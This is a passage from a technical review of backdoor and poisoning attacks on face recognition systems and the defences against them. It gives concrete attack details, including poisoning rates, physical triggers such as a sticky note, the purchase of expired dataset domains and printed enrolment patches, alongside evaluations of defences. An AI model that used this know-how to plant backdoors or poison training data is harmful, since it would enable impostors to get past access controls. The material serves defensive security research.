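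The attack can still work when the false landmarks flicker. A system that takes a single picture may capture one with false landmarks, and an impostor who waits gets many chances. But the attack needs a crooked crop both at enrolment and at the later visit. A system that compared landmarks across consecutive pictures could detect the flicker, because the eye landmarks would jump back and forth while the face hardly moved.

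### A sticky note held to the face

Le Roux and colleagues used a beige sticky note as the trigger for the extractor. They took 20 photographs of the hand-held note at different angles, cut out the note and added it to training faces using Expectation over Transformation. In digital tests, the backdoored MobileFaceNet matched all pairs of faces with the note and was about as accurate as before on ordinary faces. They then combined this extractor with a clean detector and a clean liveness check.

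Le Roux and colleagues collected pictures of ten people in nine sessions over two days, which gave slightly more than 50 pairs of faces per day. The survival rate was about 70% when both pictures came from the same day, but about 20% when they came from different days. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting.

The lower number is more relevant to most real attacks, because an insider would usually enrol days or weeks before the impostor arrives. If attempts were independent and each had a 20% chance, at least one of three would succeed about half the time. The impostor's chance would be lower than that, because if the light at the door is wrong for the first attempt, it is probably wrong for the next two.

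The drop also suggests that the embeddings depended on the day's conditions as well as on the note. If the backdoor were simply on or off in each picture, and any two pictures that activated it matched, an activation rate of 84% on each day would make about 70% of pairs match (0.84 × 0.84), both within a day and across days. Instead, the match rate across days fell to 20%. Some of the matches within a day may therefore have come from shared light or background. Testing the same pictures on a clean extractor would show how many, but the account of the trial does not mention such a test.

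With 50 independent pairs, a measured rate of 70% would be consistent with a true rate between about 55% and 82%, but these pairs came from only ten people and so are not independent. The trial also used only one model of webcam. If people enrol with a phone and later stand in front of a door camera, their two pictures could differ more than the pictures taken on the two days of this trial.

Le Roux and colleagues also tried handling the note badly and drawing on it. The attack failed when someone:

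- held the note so that a hand covered two or more of its sides
- crossed it out with a pen
- drew over two or more of its sides
- drew a large circle on it, either empty or filled in
- squeezed it between the fingers, so that light fell unevenly on its surface.

They conclude that the backdoor needs clean edges and large beige areas. These features survive resizing and blur, which probably explains why the note worked at all after a camera and an aligner had processed it. They are also common, so an envelope or a piece of cardboard next to a face might activate the backdoor by accident. Tests on the standard collections would be unlikely to reveal this, since few people in them are holding such objects.

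## What is known about systems in use

News coverage appears to contain no confirmed case of a backdoor in a deployed face recognition model. An early version of the best-known public list of attacks on AI systems has none either. These sources do not include vulnerability databases, which could list a case that the press never reported.

### Recorded incidents

Criminals have defeated face recognition systems in use, but apparently without backdoors. ATLAS, a list maintained by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, cites losses of more than $77 million from an "adversarial attack" on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system. This is probably the case that *Case Studies Page*, a copy of an early version of the list, describes as a camera hijack. The attackers in such a hijack feed their own video into the system in place of the camera's picture,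 which requires neither a trigger nor an altered network.

Two of the other ten cases in that copy involve face recognition. One is a misconfiguration at Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches. The other is an exercise by MITRE's own staff, which PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes as a physical attack meant to make a commercial service misidentify someone. Two more cases involve poisoned data, in Microsoft's chatbot Tay and in the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. These records therefore show that poisoning has happened outside the laboratory, but they include no case of it in a face recognition model.

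How much we can infer from the lack of reports depends on how likely someone would be to discover a backdoor and make it public. If that chance were 10% for each backdoored system, the chance of no reports at all would be 59% with five such systems and about 0.5% with fifty. On this assumption, the lack of reports is good evidence that backdoors are not common, but weak evidence that there are none.

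The real chance of discovery may be well below 10%. An owner who notices the system accepting the wrong person will probably assume it was an ordinary false match, and a supplier who finds a backdoor has commercial reasons to keep quiet. On the other hand, criminals may have had no need for backdoors, because hijacking a camera is easier than corrupting a supplier.

### Datasets whose pictures can change

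A backdoor could reach a system through its training data. Many public datasets are only lists of web addresses with a label for each picture, and developers download the pictures themselves. If a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of several such datasets an attacker could control this way. Three of the datasets consist of faces labelled with names. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

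| Dataset | Pictures | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Pictures that buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | about 4,400 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | about 610 |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 |

All three shares are above 0.05%, the lowest poisoning rate at which the patch backdoor on MobileFaceNet still worked. But at that rate the attack used 2,900 pictures, and it failed with 580. If the number of pictures matters more than their share, $1,000 would buy enough only in VGG Face.

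The attacker cannot change the names in the list, but putting a stranger's face with a trigger at an address listed under Anna's name has the same effect as relabelling the stranger as Anna. Getting enough pictures under one name is harder. VGG Face covers 2,622 people, so 4,400 pictures would average fewer than two per person, although an expired fan site might hold many pictures of one celebrity. If the pictures were scattered over many names, the attack would resemble the experiments with shuffled names, which worked much less well in a simulated pipeline than on isolated extractors.

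Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged requests for pictures to find out whether anyone still downloads these datasets. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on those domains. By this strict measure, VGG Face had at least 3 downloads a month, FaceScrub 7 and PubFig 15. The logs do not show who the visitors were or whether any of them built a commercial product.

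Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, and found one, which belonged to a speculator and returned advertisements. This result is weak evidence about face recognition, because they searched only two general image collections, CC3M and LAION-400M, and none of the face datasets. Even in those collections, they checked only the domains with more than ten pictures in CC3M and a sample of a few thousand domains in LAION-400M.

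A simple defence is to publish a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. FaceScrub and PubFig include hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all the download programs ignored them. After they warned the maintainers of the ten datasets in their original study, six adopted the recommended checks. Three large collections that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

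Since then, there have been more warnings than new measurements on faces. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls poisoning of web-scale data "increasingly practical", cites Carlini and colleagues, and urges organisations to verify where their data comes from. A developer who buys a face dataset as a single file is safe from later changes to websites, but has to trust whoever collected and packaged the pictures.

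The Register's *You too can fool AI facial recognition systems by wearing glasses* (2017) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, needed only five poisoned pictures among 600,000 to plant a backdoor. A more flexible backdoor that responded to a general pattern took 50. In both cases the trigger made the network classify the face as somebody from its training data, so the numbers do not carry over to open-set recognition and often make poisoning current extractors look easier than it is.

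### Weights, training and chips from outside

Many developers start from a network that somebody else has trained, and they inherit whatever it has learned. Zehavi and colleagues showed that an attacker can edit a public feature extractor without retraining it.

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor for general image networks. It activates only when the trigger is in the picture and the buyer has customised the network by prompt learning, a method that adapts a network to a new task with little computation. In one test before customisation, triggered pictures produced the attacker's output 0.10% of the time, the same as on a clean network. After customisation, the rate on standard image tests was close to 99%. A buyer who tested the network only before adapting it could therefore miss the backdoor.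 The experiments did not involve faces, and the attack would not affect a buyer who used an extractor as delivered.

A company that outsources all of its training also lets the supplier change the loss function, but All-to-One attacks do not require such a change. The main advantage for a malicious supplier is that nobody else sees the data, so 2,900 pictures under one name would not attract attention.

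An attacker could also use the chip that runs the network. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack by researchers at the Universities of Tennessee and Florida that splits a backdoor between the network and the chip. The attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that a trigger makes them produce unusually high values. One small circuit in the chip detects these values, and a second raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

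The simplest version of the HAMLOCK attack succeeded on every triggered picture when the network ran on the altered chip. On an ordinary chip, the same network misclassified fewer than 1% of those pictures. The attack could matter for phones and door terminals that use specialised chips from outside suppliers. However, HAMLOCK raises the score of one class, and a face extractor in use outputs an embedding instead of class scores. An attacker would have to make the circuit change the embedding, which these experiments did not test.

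### Tests on commercial services

Researchers have attacked several commercial face recognition services, but the published tests described here all used the suppliers' unmodified networks. These tests show how the networks respond to unusual patterns, but they do not show whether any of the networks contains a backdoor.

Li and colleagues tested the lamp attack on two services by adding simulated stripes to pictures from a standard collection. The services were Baidu and one named in the paper as "Clarify", probably Clarifai. Each impostor had three attempts.

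Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *UniID*, attacked Face++ and ArcSoft without requiring the impostor to wear anything. An insider enrols with a printed patch on the face, computed to move the insider's embedding towards the average embedding of one or more accomplices. Afterwards, the system accepts both the insider and the accomplices with bare faces. The table gives the results for one accomplice.

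| Service | Pattern at enrolment | Pattern on the impostor | Type of test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Stripes of one colour | Similar stripes | Simulated | 17% |
| Baidu | Coloured stripes | Similar stripes | Simulated | 88% |
| "Clarify" | Stripes of one colour | Similar stripes | Simulated | 65% |
| "Clarify" | Coloured stripes | Similar stripes | Simulated | 85% |
| Face++ | Printed patch | None | 20 volunteers | 87% |
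| ArcSoft | Printed patch | None | 20 volunteers | 86% |

The stripe results probably overstate the attacker's chances, since real lamps did much worse in the trial on phones. The stripes also made some victims harder to recognise. When "Clarify" had stored a picture with coloured stripes, it recognised the same person in normal light only 84% of the time, compared with about 95% when it had stored an ordinary picture. Some victims would have been asked to enrol again, which would remove the striped picture from the database.

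The UniID results are stronger because they come from real patches and cameras. The patch was 7 centimetres wide and 3.5 centimetres high and covered part of the eyebrows and nose. With two accomplices, the attack worked for both 41% of the time on Face++ and 47% on ArcSoft, and with three or more it almost never worked. As with Master Face attacks, one embedding cannot be close to those of many people. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that the insider choose accomplices whose embeddings are already close to the insider's and to each other.

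Bright light also limited the attack. It succeeded more than 80% of the time between 200 and 400 lux, typical of a lit room, but only about 10% of the time at 600 lux. Even an overcast day usually gives more than 1,000 lux, so the results apply mainly indoors, although Wu and colleagues argue that outdoor light is usually below 600 lux unless the camera faces the sun. All the systems they attacked used ordinary colour cameras, and a system that also used infrared might respond differently.

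The patch is conspicuous, so the attack depends on nobody checking the enrolment picture. Wu and colleagues surveyed 52 people who had used face recognition, and 85% said nobody had supervised them when they enrolled. UniID, like FIBA, is therefore a serious alternative to a backdoor for an attacker with an insider, and it has the added advantage of leaving the impostor's face bare.

### Why accuracy evaluations miss backdoors

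Buyers often rely on independent accuracy tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known ones. Suppliers submit their software, and NIST measures its error rates on large collections of photographs that the suppliers cannot see, such as visa and border pictures. Keeping the pictures secret prevents suppliers from tuning their software to the test, but it doesn't help expose a backdoor, because the pictures would contain the trigger only by accident.

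Accidental triggers hardly affect an evaluation's score. Suppose one picture in 10,000 happens to contain something that resembles the trigger. An All-to-One backdoor needs the trigger in both pictures of a pair, which would happen in about one pair in 100 million. If the ordinary false match rate is one in a million, the backdoor would raise it by 1%. An evaluation could reveal a trigger as common as sunglasses, but an attacker can choose something rarer.

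Without the trigger, backdoored networks score like clean ones. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes them as behaving well on public test data. In laboratory tests of extractors, backdoors likewise changed false rejections only slightly, by much less than honest suppliers differ from one another. An evaluation also covers only the version the supplier submitted, so a later update could contain a backdoor that the tested version did not.

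### Legal duties and standards

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components. It does not prescribe a particular test for backdoors. The Act applies in stages, and the duties for high-risk systems take effect late in the schedule.

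The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses includes remote identification, such as searching for people in a crowd, but excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A door that compares Anna's face with the record for her badge would probably not count as high-risk. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with component suppliers, so that the developers get the information they need to comply. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt, so this requirement may not cover extractors downloaded from public repositories.

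The main international standards for testing biometric systems focus on risks other than backdoors. ISO/IEC 19795 covers measuring error rates, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers testing liveness checks against objects such as printed photographs and masks. A backdoored liveness check could pass an ISO/IEC 30107-3 test because it would reject every photograph and mask that did not carry the trigger.

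## Tests of defences applied during training

Unlike the buyer of a finished model, someone who trains a network can inspect the training pictures and monitor what the network learns from them. For a long time, defenders of open-set extractors did not use this advantage. According to Le Roux and colleagues, Voth and colleagues warned in a 2025 paper that no defence against backdoors in these extractors existed.

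### Early Identity Pruning

Le Roux and colleagues responded with a training procedure called Early Identity Pruning. During training, the extractor's extra layer predicts a name for every picture, and the procedure tracks the share of each person's pictures that it labels correctly. Every 500 batches, the procedure deletes the person with the highest accuracy from the training set and resets the counts for everyone. It stops once it has deleted ten people.

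With batches of 1,024 pictures, the 500 batches between deletions cover about 9% of MS1MV2, so a typical person appears about six times in that interval. The tenth deletion comes at batch 5,000, before the network has trained on the whole dataset once.

The procedure relies on an observation by Le Roux and colleagues. When they trained an extractor from scratch, faces with the trigger usually began to match each other earlier than ordinary faces of one person did. The group suggests that networks learn coarse patterns, such as the triggers, before the fine detail of faces. This explanation fits stripes better than the noise patch, in which neighbouring pixels vary at random. A simpler explanation is that the patch looks nearly the same in every picture, while a face changes with pose, light and age.

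The poisoned name also has far more pictures than any other. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it has about 290,000, compared with 68 for a typical person, so the network trains on it over 4,000 times as often. The network may learn the backdoor quickly because the trigger is simple, because there are so many poisoned pictures, or both. If the number of pictures matters most, the procedure will work less well against an attacker who poisons fewer.

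The printed algorithm contains an error that needs correcting before use. The text and a comment in the algorithm specify deleting the identity predicted most accurately, but the instruction selects the one with the lowest accuracy. If, between two deletions, the network correctly labelled none of one person's six pictures, one of another person's seven, and 24,000 of the 25,600 under the poisoned name, the accuracies would be 0%, 14% and 94%. Early in training, thousands of other people would tie with the first person at 0%. The instruction would select from that group and leave the poisoned name in the data. The error is probably only in print, because the reported results would make no sense if the experiments had used the minimum.

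### Results on five extractors

Le Roux and colleagues tested the procedure on the five extractor designs they had attacked. In all five, the attack's success rate was zero after about batch 3,000. The procedure had deleted at most six names by then, so the poisoned name must have been among them. With no triggered pictures left in the data, the network gradually lost its response to the trigger.

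The other nine deletions remove people who are not involved in the attack, but at 68 pictures each, that is about 600 of the 5.8 million pictures. Le Roux and colleagues say the protected networks are about as accurate as a normally trained one, but they give no figures in their account of the test.

The procedure deletes the pictures of ten people whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, so the deletion is not evidence of an attack. The developer could detect an attack by looking at the deleted pictures, because several thousand with the same patch in the same corner would be hard to miss.

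The account of the test also omits the poisoning rate. If it was 5%, as in most of the group's attacks on extractors, the result applies only to an attacker who poisons a hundred times more data than necessary. At 0.05%, the lowest rate that still worked, the poisoned name would appear about 256 times between deletions. That is enough to measure its accuracy well, but it is unknown whether the network would learn the trigger early enough.

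A dataset with fewer pictures per person would cause a different problem. *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition* (2017) describes MegaFace2, which has 4.75 million pictures of 672,057 people. In 500 batches, the average person would appear less than once. If someone appeared once and the network labelled that picture correctly by luck, their accuracy would be 100% and they could be deleted before the poisoned name. A developer would have to wait longer between deletions or ignore people with very few pictures.

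### Attacks that the test leaves out

The procedure assumes training from scratch, but the backdoored extractors in the group's main experiments started as clean networks already trained for 120 epochs. Such a network already recognises most of the people in the training set, so ordinary identities would have high accuracies from the first batch, while the poisoned identity would start with a lower one. The ranking could then point to the wrong people. This gap is serious because developers often fine-tune existing networks to save computing power.

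An attacker could also spread the triggered pictures over many names. If the names are random, as in the experiments with shuffled names, no poisoned name stands out. That variant did plant an All-to-One backdoor, but the backdoor rarely survived a whole pipeline when the trigger was a small patch. Spreading the pictures over five or six names might not evade the procedure. The network could guess the right name from the trigger alone about a fifth of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary people is still close to zero, and each deletion would make the remaining names easier to guess. If more than ten names were poisoned, some would always remain.

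Le Roux and colleagues report no test of the procedure on clean-label attacks, in which the target's own face also helps the network predict the name. This omission matters less for small patches, because clean-label attacks that used them barely worked even without the defence. They also report no test against an attacker who knows the defence and chooses a trigger that the network learns no faster than a face.

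Research on person re-identification suggests that triggers may not always be easy to separate by how fast a network learns them. Re-identification networks match pictures of the same pedestrian from different cameras and, like face extractors, must work on people who were not in the training data. *DiffPhysBA* (2024) tested the defence CBD, which also assumes that a network learns a backdoor more easily than the real task. CBD briefly trains one network so that it learns mainly the backdoor. It then trains a second network to rely on different features from the first, and adjusts how much each training picture counts.

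On one standard collection, CBD lowered the attack's success rate only from 96.4% to 91.7%, and from 94.4% to 86.5% with physical triggers. On a harder collection, the rate fell from 88.6% to 86.7%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped by five percentage points. CBD keeps the poisoned pictures and changes their weight, whereas Early Identity Pruning removes a whole identity. CBD's failure therefore does not imply that Early Identity Pruning would fail, but it does show that the assumption they share can be too weak to build a defence on, at least for some triggers.

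### How strict a limit on pictures would have to be

Le Roux and colleagues also advise developers to train extractors on large datasets with many identities and to limit the number of pictures of each person. They base this on their poisoning-rate experiment, in which the attack worked with an average of about one poisoned picture every two batches (a rate of 0.05%) but failed with about one every ten (0.01%).

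*How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) reports that MS1MV2 contains 85,742 people. The successful attack used 2,900 poisoned pictures, which is 43 times the average number of pictures per person, and the failed attack used 580, which is still more than eight times the average. A limit of 500 pictures per person would therefore keep the number of poisoned pictures under a single name below the number used in the failed attack, without affecting a typical person.

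The same calculation gives very different results for other datasets. The averages in the table come from *WebFace260M* (2021), which compares face datasets. The last two columns apply the two poisoning rates to the size of each dataset.

| Dataset | Pictures | Average per person | Pictures at 0.05% | Pictures at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaFace2 | 4.75 million | 7 | 2,380 | 475 |
| MS1MV2 | 5.8 million | 68 | 2,900 | 580 |
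| VGGFace2 | 3.3 million | 363 | 1,650 | 330 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 1,000 | 1,300 | 260 |

In VGG Face, a poisoned identity with 1,300 pictures would hardly stand out, and a limit of 260 pictures per identity would discard about three quarters of the average person's pictures. The advice to limit the size of identities should therefore be combined with the advice to use many of them. Even a collection with a low average can contain very large identities. The largest in MegaFace2 has 2,469 pictures, or 0.052% of the collection, so an attacker's 2,380 pictures would not make the poisoned identity the largest.

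A limit on pictures per person might reduce accuracy less than the number of discarded pictures suggests. *Class Balanced Training for Deep Face Recognition* (2020) describes face datasets in which a few people have many pictures and most have few, and finds that this imbalance can harm recognition. Removing pictures of the people who have the most would reduce the imbalance. However, the advice to set a limit is an inference from the poisoning-rate experiment, and Le Roux and colleagues do not report training a network on a dataset with such a limit.

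If forgetting between batches explains why the attack fails at low rates, the right limit also depends on the batch size. With 500 poisoned pictures in MS1MV2, a batch of 1,024 contains 0.09 on average, but a batch of 8,192 contains 0.7, which is more than the average in the attack that succeeded. A developer using batches that large would need a limit well below 500. Deng and colleagues used batches of 512 for *ArcFace*, and the same limit would be safer at that size.

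The limit applies to each name, so it does not restrict the total number of triggered pictures. An attacker could put 2,900 pictures under six names and stay below 500 for each. The large margin loss would then pull triggered faces towards six weight vectors at once. If those vectors are perpendicular, the direction midway between them has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.41, with each. Triggered faces that settled near this direction would still match one another. This outcome is untested, but the experiments with shuffled names suggest that training could produce it.

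### Older filters and the majority problem

Before anyone studied backdoors in open-set extractors, researchers had developed filters that look for poisoned pictures among those with the same label. Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues (2022), in *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition*, describe two of them. Activation clustering examines the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, typically by splitting those for each label into two groups and treating the smaller group as suspicious. Spectral signatures give each picture an outlier score. If $r_i$ is the feature vector of picture $i$, $\mu$ the average for its label and $v$ the direction in which the vectors for that label vary most, the score is

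$$\big(v \cdot (r_i - \mu)\big)^2$$

The developer removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains the network again.

Both filters work best when the poisoned pictures are a minority under their label. Suppose that along $v$ every genuine picture lies at 0 and every triggered one at 1. If 10% of the pictures carry the trigger, the average is 0.1, so triggered pictures score 0.81, genuine ones score 0.01, and the filter removes the triggered ones.

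In the smallest successful attack on MS1MV2, the target's name has 2,900 triggered pictures and about 68 genuine ones. The average is 0.977, so triggered pictures score about 0.0005 and genuine ones 0.95. The filter would therefore remove the genuine pictures and keep the triggered ones. A developer could still treat any name whose pictures fall into two clearly separate groups as suspicious, and look at the pictures to decide which group is wrong.

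The same problem affects a cleaning method that Deng and colleagues built into a later version of *ArcFace*. The method gives each identity several centres instead of one. Most clean faces cluster around the dominant centre, while mislabelled and difficult faces cluster around the others, so the developer can discard the faces outside the dominant cluster. This works well for images scraped from the web, where errors are usually in the minority. If an identity's images were heavily poisoned, the ones containing the trigger would probably form the dominant cluster.

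Zelenkova and colleagues saw other drawbacks in the filters: retraining takes a lot of computation, and discarding pictures reduces accuracy when the dataset is small. Their own method, BA-BAM, uses a separate network to classify each picture as clean or poisoned. It keeps the suspicious pictures but adds noise to them so that the network being trained cannot learn the trigger. They report that the attack then succeeded at most 20% of the time and that accuracy fell by no more than 2.4%.

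These results come from networks with a fixed list of identities and from clean-label attacks. The separate network also has to learn what poisoned pictures look like, yet Zelenkova and colleagues assume the defender does not know the trigger. A filter trained to detect one kind of patch may miss another.

### Asking vision-language models to inspect the pictures

A more recent method needs no poisoned examples. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) used five vision-language models (AI models that can answer questions about images) to check each picture for stickers, unnatural make-up, digitally inserted accessories and similar signs. They treated a picture as poisoned if at least three models flagged it. This method does not depend on how many pictures a name has, so a poisoned majority would not mislead it.

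Wahida and colleagues report that they detected and repaired poisoned pictures with 100% accuracy. But they used only 100 pictures from each of three collections, one of which shows objects such as aeroplanes and birds, and poisoned 10 to 17% of them. A method that finds all of 17 poisoned pictures could still miss up to about 16% in the long run. One that raises no false alarms among 83 clean pictures could still wrongly flag up to 3.5%, which would be about 200,000 pictures in MS1MV2. Screening that collection with five models would take 29 million queries, whereas Wahida and colleagues used the models' web interfaces and sorted the answers by hand.

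Wahida and colleagues' repair step is harder to use than their detection step. It changes the pixels of a suspicious picture until a classifier assigns it the name on its label. That classifier must be trained only on clean data, but they assume that the defender has no dataset known to be clean. The label must also be correct. In a poison-label attack it is false, so the repair would make a stranger's picture look more like the target to the network. Deleting the suspicious pictures would avoid both problems, and a developer with millions of pictures could spare them.

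### Detectors and liveness checks

Defences based on identities do not carry over to the other networks in the pipeline. A liveness check, for example, has only two labels, so deleting the better-learned one would leave nothing to distinguish. For these networks, Le Roux and colleagues recommend existing defences for classifiers, preferably ones already tried on faces.

A detector's training data is annotated with boxes and landmarks instead of names. For detectors, Le Roux and colleagues refer to the recommendations in their earlier paper and add no new test. One possible check, based on how the attacks work, would be to run a second detector from a different source over the training pictures and compare its output with the annotations. It would find no face where an annotation marks a square of noise, and its landmarks would differ from ones rotated by 30 degrees by far more than its usual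 error. Small, blurred faces would cause false alarms, because detectors often miss them or misplace their landmarks, so the check would probably work better on close-up portraits than on street scenes.

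## Tests of defences applied to finished models and running systems

The buyer of a finished network usually gets the weights but not the training pictures, so they can only study the weights, run pictures through the network, or add checks around it while it is in use. Most tools for this were developed for networks with a fixed list of classes. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) lists ten earlier detection methods, none of which had been evaluated on open-set recognition.

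### Reconstructing the trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, try to recover the trigger from the network itself. For each class $i$, software searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign every picture to that class. Call its size, in pixels, $\delta_i$. If the network has a backdoor with target $t$ and trigger $T$, the trigger itself is such a pattern, so

$$\delta_t \leq |T| \ll \min_{i \neq t} \delta_i$$

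Suppose that making the network identify every face as the same person takes about 2,000 changed pixels for most people on its list, but only 225 for Anna. Anna is then the likely target, and the 225 pixels are roughly the trigger. The defender needs only the network, some correctly labelled pictures and enough computing power.

An open-set extractor has no classes to search over, because developers discard the layer that held them. Even if a supplier delivered that layer, an extractor trained on MS1MV2 would require 85,742 searches, one per identity. For a One-to-One backdoor, the search would have to cover every ordered pair of identities, more than seven billion.

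A buyer could instead search for a small pattern that makes the embeddings of different people similar, which requires no classes. But FIBA finds such patterns on clean extractors too, so the buyer would have to judge whether a pattern is suspiciously small. The search would give only one result per network, instead of results for thousands of classes that can be compared with each other. Clean extractors of the same design could provide a baseline, if the buyer had some.

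Diffuse triggers are also difficult to reconstruct. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that existing reconstruction methods assume a static pattern in the image and fail on triggers such as a change of image style. Faint stripes are a static pattern, but they cover the whole face, so a search for an unusually small trigger may miss them.

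### Fine-tuning and pruning

Other methods are meant to remove a backdoor without first finding the trigger. In fine-tuning, the buyer continues training on clean pictures so that the network stops responding to the trigger. In pruning, the buyer deletes neurons that contribute little on ordinary pictures, assuming that the backdoor depends on them.

Extractors can lose their response to a trigger, as they did when Early Identity Pruning removed the poisoned identity from the training data. But those networks were early in training, when weights usually change a lot, and a finished network may retain more of the backdoor. Backdoors in detectors seem harder to remove. Further training on clean data hardly weakened the *BadDet* attack that makes a detector report objects that aren't there. A Face Generation Attack uses the same method, so a buyer can't count on fine-tuning to remove it.

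Pruning can damage the network. *Neural Cleanse* reports that an earlier method called Fine-Pruning quickly made a traffic-sign classifier less accurate.

A buyer who knows the trigger could try unlearning it by training the network on pictures of many people who show the trigger, each labelled with the correct name. One of the failed Master Face attacks by Le Roux and colleagues used similar training. The resulting networks matched only 0.5 to 9.4% of pairs in which both faces carried the patch, but up to 85% of pairs in which both carried stripes. Unlearning might therefore work for patches but do little against stripes. This evidence is indirect, because those networks had no backdoor to begin with and their training included an extra loss term.

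### Comparing two extractors

Model pairing does not try to repair the network. The system runs two extractors on every picture and raises an alarm when they disagree. Their embeddings can't be compared directly, because each network arranges people in its own way. The method therefore has four steps:

1. The operator chooses one extractor as the reference and another as the probe. Either network can take either role.
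2. The operator trains a translator, a single layer that converts a probe embedding $e$ into the reference network's space as $We + c$. Both extractors process the same faces, and training adjusts $W$ and $c$ to make the translated embedding as similar as possible to the reference embedding.
3. The operator measures this similarity on clean pictures and sets a threshold that only a small share of them, such as 1%, fall below.
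4. In use, every new picture goes through both extractors, and a similarity below the threshold raises an alarm.

Unnervik and colleagues trained the translator in a few seconds on a consumer graphics card, using about 13,000 pictures without names. A simple formula is enough because earlier research found that the embeddings of different face networks are roughly linear transformations of one another.

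Suppose the reference model maps Ben's picture to (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the probe model maps it to (0.6, 0.8, 0). The trained translator moves the last number of the probe's embedding to the front, which makes the two embeddings identical. When Ben shows a trigger, a backdoor in the probe makes it output (0.6, 0, 0.8), its embedding for Anna. The translator turns this into (0.8, 0.6, 0), while the clean reference still outputs Ben's embedding. The similarity drops to 0.36, which would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5.

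For the test, Unnervik and colleagues planted One-to-One backdoors in FaceNet extractors. One trigger was a large checkerboard on the cheek, and the other was a small white square around a black pixel in the middle of the face. The square was harder to learn, with an average attack success rate of 39% compared with 99% for the checkerboard. They kept only networks that scored at least 80% on attack success, on general accuracy, and on recognising the impostor and the victim without the trigger. This left 23 networks with the checkerboard and six with the square.

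These networks were paired with other FaceNets and with a ready-made InsightFace extractor that has a different design and was trained on different data. The table gives the share of triggered pictures that raised no alarm, at thresholds that flag 1% or 5% of clean pictures.

| Reference | Probe | Checkerboard, 1% | Checkerboard, 5% | Small square, 1% | Small square, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
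| Backdoored FaceNet | Clean FaceNet | 0.6% | 0.0% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| Clean FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 1.5% | 0.0% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | InsightFace | 36.6% | 1.9% | 33.2% | 4.9% |
| InsightFace | Backdoored FaceNet | 49.3% | 12.8% | 32.4% | 6.6% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 31.2% | 2.0% | 12.2% | 3.6% |

At a door with 1,000 visits a day, the 5% threshold would cause about 50 false alarms and the 1% threshold about ten. A threshold that flagged only one clean picture in 1,000 would cause fewer, but it missed up to 91% of triggered pictures.

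An alarm also does not prove that there is a backdoor. With two clean extractors and the 5% threshold, between 13% and 31% of pictures with a trigger raised an alarm, because the trigger pattern alone made the networks disagree. With the 1% threshold, at most 4.2% did.

Pairs of FaceNets with one clean member did best, probably because networks with the same design and training data give similar results on ordinary faces. Unnervik and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to plant exactly the same backdoor in both networks, which is hard if the networks come from different suppliers. But if both suppliers used the same poisoned public dataset, both networks could learn the same backdoor and identify the same wrong person. A buyer is safer pairing networks trained on different data, as in the InsightFace pairs, despite their higher miss rates.

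Model pairing does not require a network known to be clean, although Le Roux and colleagues write that it needs at least one. In the last row of the table, the two networks in each pair had different backdoors. Including a network known to be clean helps after an alarm, because the operator then knows which network to suspect.

Le Roux and colleagues suppose that model pairing would also work against All-to-One attacks, but they did not test it. The idea is plausible because a backdoored extractor moves Ben's triggered face to the region reserved for the trigger, while a clean one keeps it near Ben's usual embedding, so the two embeddings should differ. The system would also have two chances to detect the attack, since the insider also has to show the trigger at enrolment.

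Pairing may be less sensitive to the weight edits by Zehavi and colleagues, because merging two people moves each one's embedding to a point midway between them. If the original embeddings were perpendicular, the similarity between the old and new positions is about 0.71, a much smaller change than moving to another person's embedding.

The method also requires more computation at run time because two extractors must process every picture. The less accurate extractor limits how well the pair works.

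### Looking for unusual weights

Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, earlier looked for backdoors in the weights. Clean networks trained on the same data end up with slightly different weights, partly because the training images come in a different order. A buyer who knows how much clean networks vary can treat a network outside that range as suspicious.

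They trained 30 clean and 22 backdoored FaceNets and examined one layer near the output. Its weights form 1,792 lists of 512 numbers, which they compressed to 76 numbers each. They then used 18 of the clean networks to fit a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model made of many bell-shaped clouds that show where such lists usually lie. A new network's score is the product of the probabilities of all its lists,

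$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{1792} P(x_j)$$

so a small number of very unusual lists is enough to lower it sharply. Every backdoored network scored below all 12 of the remaining clean ones.

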